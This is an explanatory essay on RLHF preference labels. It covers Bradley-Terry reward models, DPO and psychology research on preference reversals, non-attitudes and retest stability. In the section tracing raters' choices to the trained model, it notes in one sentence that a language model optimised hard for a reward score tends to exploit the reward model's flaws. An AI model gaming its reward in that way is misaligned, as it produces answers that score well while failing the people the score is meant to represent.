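# Human preference labels in AI training: fixed data or products of the conditions of feedback

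## What is a preference label, and what does training assume about it?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. In part of post-training, a human rater (also called an annotator or labeler) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, or scores a single answer. A preference label is the record of that judgement.

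The best-known use of such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers train a second model, the reward model, on many labels so that it can score any answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This method is appealing because nobody has to define a good answer in advance. A kind tone or a clear explanation is hard to define in code, but people can still pick the better of two examples.

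Training on preference labels usually assumes that the rater already prefers one of the answers and that the label records this preference with slight error. The rival view is that raters often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the situation makes prominent (a constructed preference). If so, a different way of asking could have produced a different label without anyone making a mistake.

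### From the rater's screen to the trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. Answer A warmly acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and tells the user to pick the one or two points that matter most. Answer B briskly tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and not overthink it. Neither answer is wrong, but suppose a rater sees both and has to choose one.

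Rating scales vary. In Anthropic's early work on Claude, raters conversed with the model and marked their preference between two replies on an eight-point scale. The scale had no midpoint, so they could not declare a tie, though a common five-point version allows one. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that Anthropic and others reduced the scale to a binary choice before training. A rater who found reply A marginally better than reply B and a rater who found it far better therefore produce the same record, which contains the prompt, A as the chosen reply and B as the rejected one. The label is also relative, so a reply can be marked as chosen even when both are factually wrong.

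Engineers use a large collection of these records to train the reward model. They usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number. They give it prompts with answers and adjust it until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

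Raters don't need to see those new answers. Through what the reward model generalises from it, one person's choice of the warm reply can slightly influence how the language model talks to other people about exams, job interviews and divorces. The reward model's score only approximates what people want, and a language model optimised hard for that score tends to exploit its flaws, so engineers also limit how far the language model drifts from where it started.

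### The Bradley-Terry model

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the warm answer scores 2 and the brisk one scores 1, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the formula predicts that 73% of choices go to the warm answer. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

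The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. The labels therefore contain no information about where "good" begins, and a high score means only that an answer would beat others with lower scores.

To fit the scores, engineers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions match the labels. For one label it is

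loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) )

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater made. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, a label for A costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. Now imagine that 100 raters judge this one pair and 73 choose A. The average loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed share, that is, at a gap of log(73/27), or very nearly 1. Real datasets seldom have 100 labels for a single pair, and the reward model has to pool what it learns across similar prompts and answers, but the principle is the same.

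The size of a score gap reflects how consistently raters choose one answer over another, not how strongly they prefer it. If every rater finds A very slightly better than B, the fitted gap is large. If half the raters love A and the other half hate it, the gap is zero, just as it would be if nobody could tell the two answers apart.

The formula also forces preferences into a line. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and no set of scores can represent raters who mostly choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, traces the confidence in a single scale to a theorem of 1947 by von Neumann and Morgenstern: a person whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising one numerical utility. He argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences drift, depend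 on framing and can run in circles. (The theorem is about choices between gambles, which raters do not face, so its failure alone does not sink the reward model. Drift and framing are the more serious charges.)

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which adjusts the language model on the labels themselves. This does not avoid the assumption. In place of r(A), DPO puts a quantity computed from the language model:

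β × log( probability of A under the model in training / probability of A under the starting model )

where β is a constant that the engineers set. The rest of the loss is the same Bradley-Terry expression, with the same dependence on a gap between two numbers. The language model has in effect become its own reward model.

In both methods the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on how someone worded the rater's question or how long the rater had. The textbook describes each item as having a latent strength and observed choices as a "noisy reflection" of it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls this the stable target assumption. It assumes that for a given prompt there is one fixed probability that people prefer one answer to the other, that disagreement among raters is noise around that probability, and that enough labels will average the noise away.

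A fitted reward model can serve as a summary of what certain raters chose under certain conditions, blended together if the conditions differed. RLHF uses the model's scores as a measure of what people want in general, which is a stronger assumption than the arithmetic requires.

### Three senses of "fixed"

Arguments about whether preference data are fixed often slide between different claims.

Nobody disputes that a preference label is fixed in one sense, as a record. Once the rater has chosen, the file contains "A over B", and that entry stays the same over time, whichever model trains on it.

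Another assumption is that the preference behind the record is stable, so that the same rater would favour the warm answer next week, on a different screen, and with ten minutes to think instead of one. This is an empirical claim, and the reason to doubt it predates chatbots. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that reinforcement learning took its mathematics from control engineering, where a reward is a stable function, so the same action in the same state returns the same value. A thermostat's target temperature is stable in this way, but human preferences, they write, drift constantly with experience. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that many responses from raters do not express a preference at all.

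The last claim is a normative one about authority, that the label settles which answer is better and training should move the model towards it. Stability does not establish this, because a rater might consistently choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy correct one, and most people would still not want a model to learn from that choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this kind of error among the common sources of error in preference data. Instability does not rule out authority either. If a rater changes her mind after checking the facts, there may be good reason to count her later judgment and drop the earlier one.

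The dispute is over whether the preference stays the same across occasions and ways of asking, and whether training should give the label as much authority as it does. Evidence about raters bears directly on the first question. It can inform the second, but answering that also requires specifying what the labels are for.

### Feedback conditions

Feedback conditions are the circumstances in which a rater forms a judgement. For the presentation example they would include:

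- the question: "Which answer is more helpful?" or "Which would you rather receive?"
- the instructions, which may tell raters to favour short answers, or to put safety before helpfulness
- the answer format, meaning the number of points on the scale and whether a tie is possible
- the time available for each pair
- information, such as whether the rater knows who the user is or can look up a claim
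- help, for instance a list of each answer's faults from another person or an AI model
- pay, by the hour or by the item
- workload: whether this is the tenth pair of the day or the three-hundredth
- purpose, since a contractor who applies a company's guidelines is doing something different from a user who clicks a thumbs-up on an answer they needed

The corresponding list in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also includes culture, demographics and expertise. These are traits that raters bring from one task to the next. A developer can change them only by hiring different raters, but can change the conditions for the same raters by rewriting an instruction or slowing the pace of work.

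Conditions can change even within one purchase of data. Developers often buy labels from specialist vendors, and Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, as six weeks of weekly batches. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions at the start, then use the first weeks to narrow the goals and the method. They expect to discard a larger share of these early batches. Any labels kept from the first week therefore come from raters who followed somewhat different instructions from those used in the fifth. Lambert also calls collection "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes to the interface affect what raters do.

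### Human labels in 2026

RLHF was the main post-training method when ChatGPT appeared and is now one of several. Lambert lists it alongside instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward, for instance by testing whether a mathematical answer is correct. Tasks with such a check don't need a human rater. Preference training covers the rest, largely style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Developers also use AI models instead of people to compare answers (AI feedback). Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown outside the companies that develop them.

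Anthropic and OpenAI still use human judgement to train their models. Anthropic says in its current notice on model training that human reviewers evaluate multiple responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. It uses these ratings alongside Constitutional AI, its method of training a model to follow written principles. Anthropic also says in the system card of Claude Opus 4.8 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks, according to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that keeps copies of company policy clauses. OpenAI lists AI trainers, employees, users and red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) as sources of human feedback. It also reports in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it increasingly uses synthetic data, which models generate.

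These documents establish that people still give feedback but contain almost nothing about the conditions in which they give it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the company prepared for Claude Opus 5 under European Union rules, mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning" for both text and images, as well as feedback that users send through thumbs buttons. It does not specify who supplied the preference data, or whether they were people.

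That is more than some competitors had offered. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found no European summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. But AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from Trinity College Dublin, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 among the models for which the researchers could not find a summary that they believe the law requires.

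In its disclosure law, the California Legislature (2024) asked developers for a high-level summary of their datasets, including "the types of labels used". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long. It mentions human trainers once, in a list of sources, and does not mention types of label. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept to general categories and identified no specific datasets.

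Outside researchers can study a few open collections, the largest recent ones being the HelpSteer datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA. But Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Instructions to raters are just as scarce. OpenAI published the full instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them. Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it on his book's website. So for most commercial models, outsiders can't compare what the company asked raters to prefer with what the model learned to do.

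## Is there a settled preference behind each label?

Suppose again that 100 raters compare the two answers about the presentation and 73 pick the warm one. The reward model turns this into a score gap of 1, but different states of mind could produce the same share. Every rater might lean towards the warm answer but waver a little. Or 46 might firmly prefer it while the other 54 have no view and pick at random, so half of them choose it by chance (46 + 27 = 73). Or the raters might have had no ranking until they read the question, and a question about efficiency could then have produced 40 instead of 73.

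Lambert and colleagues write that RLHF inherits from older philosophy and economics the premises that preferences exist and that any preference can be measured. They also mention dissenters, including behavioural economists who consider "preference" a convenient label for a mixture of habits, norms, duties and legal constraints. Researchers have tested for decades whether people have settled preferences, mostly with gambles and opinion surveys, and this work has produced four accounts of what lies behind an answer.

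### A stable preference plus random error

The view closest to RLHF practice does not require raters to be consistent. In a random-utility model, an answer's appeal at a given moment is a fixed value plus a random disturbance, which stands for mood, a skimmed sentence or a stray thought:

appeal of A = r(A) + ε(A)

The rater picks A if its appeal is higher than B's at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the probability of picking A is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater who picks the warm answer on three days out of four therefore fits the model. She has a weak preference, with a gap of log 3, or about 1.1, which can be calculated from how often she picks each answer. Ghafouri and colleagues, who criticize current practice, accept that training on such a preference can be defensible. They also grant that the standard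 assumptions plausibly hold for many RLHF tasks, especially where one answer is clearly better.

On this account, hurry or tiredness can make the disturbances larger, which pulls choices towards an even split. If the disturbances double in size, a gap of 1 acts like a gap of 0.5, and the 73% falls to 62%. It cannot fall below 50%, because the disturbances are equally likely to favour either answer. If a change of conditions reverses the majority, random error alone cannot explain it.

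### Preferences put together on the spot

Experiments with gambles found reversals of this kind. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value (average payout over many plays). One bet, the P bet, offered a high probability of a modest win, such as a 99% chance of $4 against a 1% chance of losing $1. The other, the $ bet, offered a smaller chance of a bigger win, such as a 33% chance of $16 against a 67% chance of losing $2. Both examples have an expected value just under $4. People first chose which bet in each pair they preferred to play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

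If both answers express one preference, the bet that someone chooses should also get the higher price. But of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. The opposite mismatch was rare, and 144 students never showed it. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

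Lichtenstein and Slovic then tested whether error alone could explain the results. Suppose that someone truly prefers the P bet with probability p, misreports this preference with probability r when choosing, and misreports it with probability s when pricing. Then the chance of choosing the P bet but pricing the $ bet higher is

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

and there are similar expressions for the other three combinations. Solving them with the observed shares gave values of p(1 − p) between 0.27 and 0.32 across three experiments. That is impossible, because p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when p is one half. And if p is one half, the two kinds of mismatch have to be equally common. In the first experiment one kind made up 42.5% of responses and the other 3.1%.

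Their explanation is that pricing and choosing involve different mental processes. People setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds, usually not far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this explanation. The size of the possible losses affected only people's choices, and the ratio of the possible wins affected only their prices.

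In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They made each decision three times and heard their earlier answers before the final one, yet 11 of them still reversed at least once. In an interview transcript released by Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen the P bet all three times. He had also priced the $ bet higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points, while pricing the P bet at 400. Repeating only the choice question or only the pricing question would have made his preference look consistent. When the researchers pressed the 11 students about their inconsistency, nine changed at least one answer and two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they felt.

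Economists had good reason to want this result disproved. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They worked from a list of 13 criticisms and possible artifacts, including the possibility that people might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study. They added special incentives, let people declare indifference and controlled for the order of the tasks, but the reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, had by then also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who were presumably experienced bettors.

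Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) concludes that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, meaning that two logically equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking. Measurements of weight meet this condition, since a pan balance and a sliding scale agree on which of two objects is heavier, but preferences often do not. When people were asked to choose between two highway safety programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People seem to choose the option that is easiest to justify, in this case on the grounds that lives matter most, whereas filling in a number forces them to trade lives against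 money.

He applies the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgical treatments or careers, so it doesn't follow that people construct every preference. A rater who sees that one answer gets a date wrong has little need to construct one. But when raters have to weigh warmth against brevity, the construction account predicts that a new question or answer format can change which answer most of them prefer, depending on which features it makes prominent. Hiring more raters to answer the same question would not reveal this effect.

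### Preferences that practice brings out

Plott later defended stable preferences while taking the reversals seriously. His discovered preference hypothesis (1996) is that people have stable preferences but need practice and real incentives to find out what they are. A reversal in a short experiment would then be a sign of inexperience.

The best evidence for this comes from experimental markets where people repeat their decisions, see the results and pay heavily for inconsistency. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1996) both eliminated reversals in such settings. He knew the second study, *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, as an unpublished manuscript. Collins and James (2015) are more cautious and say that Cox and Grether reduced reversals. Trading alone does not seem to be enough, because Knez and Smith (1986) still observed reversals after letting people trade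 bets in a market.

The effect of the penalties is also unclear. Someone who loses money whenever their prices and choices disagree has a reason to make them match, and can do so by changing either one. Their answers would look equally consistent whether they had discovered an existing preference or just settled on one to stop the losses.

Raters get a lot of practice, but people in the markets that removed reversals also saw the results of their decisions, such as how a gamble turned out. A rater who picks the warm answer doesn't find out how the presentation went. At best, the rater hears whether the label fits the buyer's instructions, and so learns what the buyer prefers. Lambert's observation that developers discard more of the early batches fits the discovery account, but it fits equally well with raters learning the rules during those weeks.

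### Answers with no view behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers people gave when surveys asked them the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that the correlations were low on several issues and that many respondents seemed to have answered more or less at random. This suggests that these people had no opinion to report and may have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

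Later survey research identified other signs of these non-attitudes. Non-attitudes don't predict behaviour or fit with the person's views on related questions, and the pattern of responses changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Well-informed people also have them on questions they have never considered. A rater who must choose between two polite replies to "Hello", with no option for a tie, is in a similar position.

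Comparing two concrete texts is often easier than judging an abstract policy, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim that all RLHF labels resemble Converse's data. The damage also depends on how raters without a view choose. If they choose effectively at random, they only dilute everyone else's preferences, as the 54 undecided raters did in the opening example. But they may well choose whichever answer comes first or looks longer, and then their labels shift the scores in one direction even though they reflect no preference.

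### Sorting labels into four kinds

Ghafouri and colleagues turn this literature into a taxonomy of rater responses, with advice on how to handle each kind:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no real preference, for example a score for a routine reply to a greeting. It contains no information about what the rater values, so developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* contains some information about the rater, but it can change with the occasion. A neutral reply to the question whether Kanye West is a good role model might seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Developers should improve the question and interpret the answers with caution.
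- A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the task, as when a rater gives a middling score to a reply that merely repeats the user's words. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if the rater has not fully made up their mind. Developers should train on it and represent real disagreement where they find it.

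A genuine preference tends to last over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, predict behaviour and fit with related attitudes. The researchers have no separate category for discovery. The closest is a genuine but "uncrystallized" preference, which they suggest may settle with deliberation.

The boundaries are less firm than the list makes them look. Coders distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference by the content being rated, asking whether they can think of any reasonable preference someone might have about it. When the researchers sorted repeated ratings this way, they classified every inconsistency on a greeting or similar pleasantry as a non-attitude, and none on a value-laden question. The coding rule nearly guarantees this result. The researchers acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the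 data.

Calling a response an artifact of the format, rather than a constructed preference, requires some idea of what the person values apart from the format. That is easy to judge when someone gives a high score to a reply that just repeats the question, but not when they are evaluating the gambles. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) traced nearly two-thirds of the reversals they observed to people "overpricing" the $ bet, but Slovic warns that the word only describes a mismatch between price and choice, and does not mean that the choice shows the true preference and the price distorts it.

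The formal version of the taxonomy also leaves out preferences that reverse when the question is asked differently. It gives each rater one of three hidden states for a pair of answers: a preference for the first, a preference for the second, or no preference. Constructed preferences appear only as a pattern of inconsistent responses.

### When "helpful" means different things

Raters with firm, lasting preferences can also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as *informative*, another as *emotionally supportive* and a third as *actionable*. Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning the same item measures different things in different people.

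Suppose a user writes that her dog has kidney disease. One answer explains the stages of the illness and the right diet, and the other mostly consoles her. Of 100 raters, 60 read "helpful" as informative and pick the explanation, while 40 read it as comforting and pick the consolation. All 100 make the same choice again if the developer repeats the question a month later, rewords the user's message or swaps the order of the answers. The labels pass every consistency check, and they would count as genuine preferences in the taxonomy.

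The reward model nevertheless learns a gap of log(60/40), or about 0.4, as though people found the explanation slightly more helpful, although none of the raters thinks that. All 100 could even agree on which answer is more informative and which is more comforting.

If the raters differed in their values, a developer could reasonably train a model to adapt to each person. But the 40 may have understood "helpful" differently, and might want the medical facts if their own dog fell ill. In that case, a personalised model would console people who want information, and it would be better to rewrite the question. To find out whether that is necessary, the developer has to ask raters what they took "helpful" to mean or compare how different groups use the criterion.

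### Would a better noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four kinds of response need different treatment. One objection is that statistical models can already handle untidy labels by giving each rater and each item its own parameters. They reply that a single noise distribution blurs the difference between labels that contain no information about values and labels whose information holds only under a particular framing. They add that less consistent raters also tended to judge prompts as less harmful, so the inconsistency they measured has a direction.

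As a claim about what a model can express, this is too strong. A developer could write the predicted gap for rater i under condition c as

gap = k(i) × (r(A) − r(B) + b(c))

Here k(i) measures how closely the rater's choices follow the scores, and b(c) measures how much the condition favours answer A. A rater who picks at random gets a k near zero, so her labels barely affect the scores. A format that favours warm answers gets a positive b. A further term could capture raters who are lenient about harm. The link between inconsistency and leniency might also come partly from the scale, since a rater who scores everything near 100 can't contradict herself by much.

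The reply is stronger as a point about data. For a rater with k = 1, if all the labels come from one condition, they can be used to estimate only the sum r(A) − r(B) + b(c). A true gap of 1 with no push from the condition gives a 73% chance of picking A. A true gap of −0.5 with a push of 1.5 gives the same chance, even though the rater prefers B. Even a million more labels from the same condition would not distinguish the two cases.

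Asking the same question in a second way helps only up to a point. If the share for A drops from 73% to 38%, the effects of the two conditions differ by 1.5 in log-odds, but this doesn't show whether the first way of asking favours A or the second favours B. Someone has to decide which condition, if either, counts as neutral, because adding parameters to the model can't settle it. Richer noise models are therefore worth having if developers vary the conditions on purpose and can defend their choice of baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting labels by their diagnostics would produce a better reward model.

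### Observations that would separate the accounts

A single label from each rater is consistent with all four accounts. Researchers can distinguish the accounts by having the same raters judge the same pairs several times while deliberately varying the conditions.

| Account | Same question again | Another way of asking | Practice with feedback | A "no preference" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference plus error | Raters waver on close pairs, seldom on clear ones | The majority may shrink but does not reverse | Less wavering, same majority | Raters use it on close pairs |
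| Construction | Answers can be very consistent | The majority can reverse, in line with what the question makes prominent | Agreement within the practised format, new reversals in a new one | Little use where the answers raise real considerations |
| Discovery | Unsteady at first, steadier later | Reversals at first | Reversals fade, and formats come to agree | Use declines with experience |
| Non-attitudes | Agreement near chance, unless raters follow a fixed cue | Answers follow position or other cues | Little change, unless raters form a view | Many raters switch to it |

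The interval between repeats also matters. If a rater picks at random because she has no preference, agreement between her answers should be about as low after a week as after a year, once she has forgotten her first answer. If she has a preference that slowly drifts, agreement should start high and decline. Raters may also have preferences on some pairs and guess on others, so high average agreement across a dataset can hide pairs on which they are guessing.

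Construction and discovery are the hardest to tell apart, because practice could make people consistent under either account. Researchers could try to distinguish them by training two groups of raters on the same pairs of answers. One group would choose between the answers in each pair, the other would score each answer separately, and both would be told how users fared with each answer. Both groups would then judge the pairs in a format that neither had used. If their rankings converge, that is good evidence that the training uncovered an existing preference. If each group keeps the ranking that its own training encouraged, practice has made a preference stable without discovering it.

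## Do raters give the same answer when asked again?

The most direct way to find out whether a rater has a settled preference is to show them the same item again later. Test-retest agreement is the share of answers that stay the same. Few such measurements exist for AI training data because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the same person rarely rates the same output twice in widely used RLHF datasets. Some of the most detailed evidence comes instead from studies of moral choices.

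Perfect agreement is the wrong benchmark for such studies. If a rater picks answer A with probability p on each occasion, two of her answers match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who answers the same question twice can give different answers even if her preference never changes. Her answers match only 61% of the time when the two options' scores differ by 1, and 91% of the time when they differ by 3. Random guessing would give 50%. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how close the options were.

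### Clear cases and close calls

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to decide which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Like a preference label, each answer was a choice between two options, but here the options were short lists of facts, such as how many years of life a patient would gain and how long they had waited. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the facts to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

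Three of the six pairs were designed to be easy and three to be controversial. Response stability is the percentage of times a person chose the patient they chose more often in a given pair. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%, and the lowest possible value is 50%. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, average stability was at least 99% on the easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% on the controversial ones. Only five people never changed an answer. The smaller study, with 19 participants, also found lower stability on the controversial pairs, but the gap was narrower.

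Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025). Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Each session again had 60 pairs, and the six repeated pairs appeared twice per session. The patients now had eight features. In the easiest repeated pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the features conflicted.

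These percentages understate how often two answers conflict. If everyone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two answers picked at random from the same person match only about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If some people never waver and the others guess, the average match rate is higher, up to about 80%. Chance also inflates the stability score. Someone who flipped a coin at each of six showings would average about 66% stability, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by luck. A stability of 80% is therefore only about 14 percentage points above guessing.

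Carelessness does not seem to explain most of the changes. In the larger 2024 study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials on the repeated pairs. They were not rushing either, since answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer on all three controversial pairs (on one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). The amount of information is not the likely cause either. One of the easy pairs differed on five features, as did all three controversial ones, but people were 99% stable on it.

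The closer the choice between two patients, the more often people changed their answer. Both teams measured closeness by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices. The model gave every patient a score based on weighted features, and a smaller gap between two scores meant a closer choice. Keswani and colleagues estimated the weights from pairs they did not repeat, so their result is not circular.

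They argue that the instability in raters' answers is more than random noise because it is linked to difficulty, complexity and thinking time. The link with difficulty doesn't establish this, since raters with stable preferences who make random errors would also change their answers most often on close calls.

### Wavering or changing the rule

A better sign that a preference has moved would be a change in how someone weighs the facts. To look for one, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict that person's choices on 10,000 new pairs. Their measure of model stability is the agreement between the two sets of predictions, corrected for chance:

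model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 90% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.8. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12), which is consistent with some drift over several days.

Each of these models is fitted to only 60 choices, so two of them would differ even if the person applied one rule throughout. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much by simulating participants who followed a fixed rule without error. In their larger study, linear models from different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 89% of all possible pairs, compared with 83% for real people. Models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 78%. So real people were less consistent than the simulated ones, but most of the apparent change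 came from fitting models to so few choices. The remaining six or seven points could come from people changing their rules, from random errors in their answers, or from both.

People varied widely around these averages. Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on both measures. The 147 who were stable on both started with relatively simple rules and made them simpler, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Another 55 often changed their answers to repeated pairs but kept much the same overall rule, which looks like ordinary wavering. The 153 who were unstable on both kept changing the weights they gave to different features. They also answered faster than the 55, so some may have given the task less thought.

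The growing simplicity in the first group fits the discovery account, in which people learn what they prefer through practice. It fits tiredness equally well, since a tired or bored participant may look only at the feature they care about most. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, although which one is right affects whether a model should follow the earlier or the later choices.

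Wavering on close calls and changing weights also pose different problems for a developer who wants to learn someone's preferences. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated both in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* to test active learning, which picks each new question to be as informative as possible. When the simulated person only wavered, one version still learned faster than a method that chose questions at random. When the person's weights varied from one question to the next, it kept this advantage only if the variation was small. Another version picks pairs on which the current model is nearly undecided, the kind of pair on which people were least consistent in the kidney studies.

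### Can a model predict an unstable rater?

Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the kidney choices and tested them on answers they had not seen. One was a neural network that used the Bradley-Terry formula and learned from one person at a time. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's data at once. This reduced the gap to 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors for every group.

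Much of the gap is unavoidable. No model can reliably predict answers that vary at random, and the researchers had sorted people partly by how closely their answers matched across sessions, so the unstable group was bound to be harder to predict.

A more informative test is whether a model's predictions get worse as its training data gets older. The researchers trained the network on a single session and tested it on later ones. In the least stable group, errors increased significantly with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions. If these people had wavered at a constant rate, the error rate would have stayed flat, so either their priorities changed within two weeks or their answers became more erratic.

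Both kidney studies asked laypeople about fictional patients, and neither covered more than a couple of weeks. The 404 people in the later study were the minority who kept coming back and passed the attention checks. Those who dropped out may well have been less consistent.

### Repeated judgements of AI answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest that is closer to RLHF. The researchers tested whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored personal information. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history and compared two answers to each, one from a model with access to details about them and one from the same model without that access. They used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten people returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier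 choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

That is low for people judging answers to their own questions, especially as the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. The figure is also imprecise. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 57% to 77%, and the real uncertainty is wider because the 75 comparisons come from only ten people. Some mismatches may be mild, since a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a change.

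Very different states of mind could also produce 68% agreement. Participants might have had an 80% chance of choosing their favoured answer each time they saw any pair. Or they might have had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and guessed on the other 64%, with half of those guesses matching by chance (36 + 32 = 68).

Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". These groups contained only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the kidney results. The difference led the researchers to test their reward model only on the 291 pairs labeled "much better". Reducing the scale to a binary choice before training discards this clue about which choices raters are likely to repeat.

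Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in PRISM, an existing public dataset in which people scored AI replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. This is not a clean retest rate, because in about half of the 136 pairs the prompts were identical but the replies were not, so a different score may have been fair. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. It is 55% in a much larger pool that the researchers describe in an appendix, with the same similarity threshold.

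Forty-four cases remained when the prompt, reply and model all had to match. In one, a person rated the same reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another, one person gave an accurate answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) scores of 89 and 15.

Large swings clearly happen, but these cases cannot show how often, because the researchers selected all 44 for being inconsistent. They classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, but that doesn't tell us the share among all labels. Scores on a 100-point scale also leave more room for inconsistency than a choice between two answers does. Someone who scores two replies at 60 and 50 one day and at 90 and 80 the next has raised both by 30 points without changing her preference between them.

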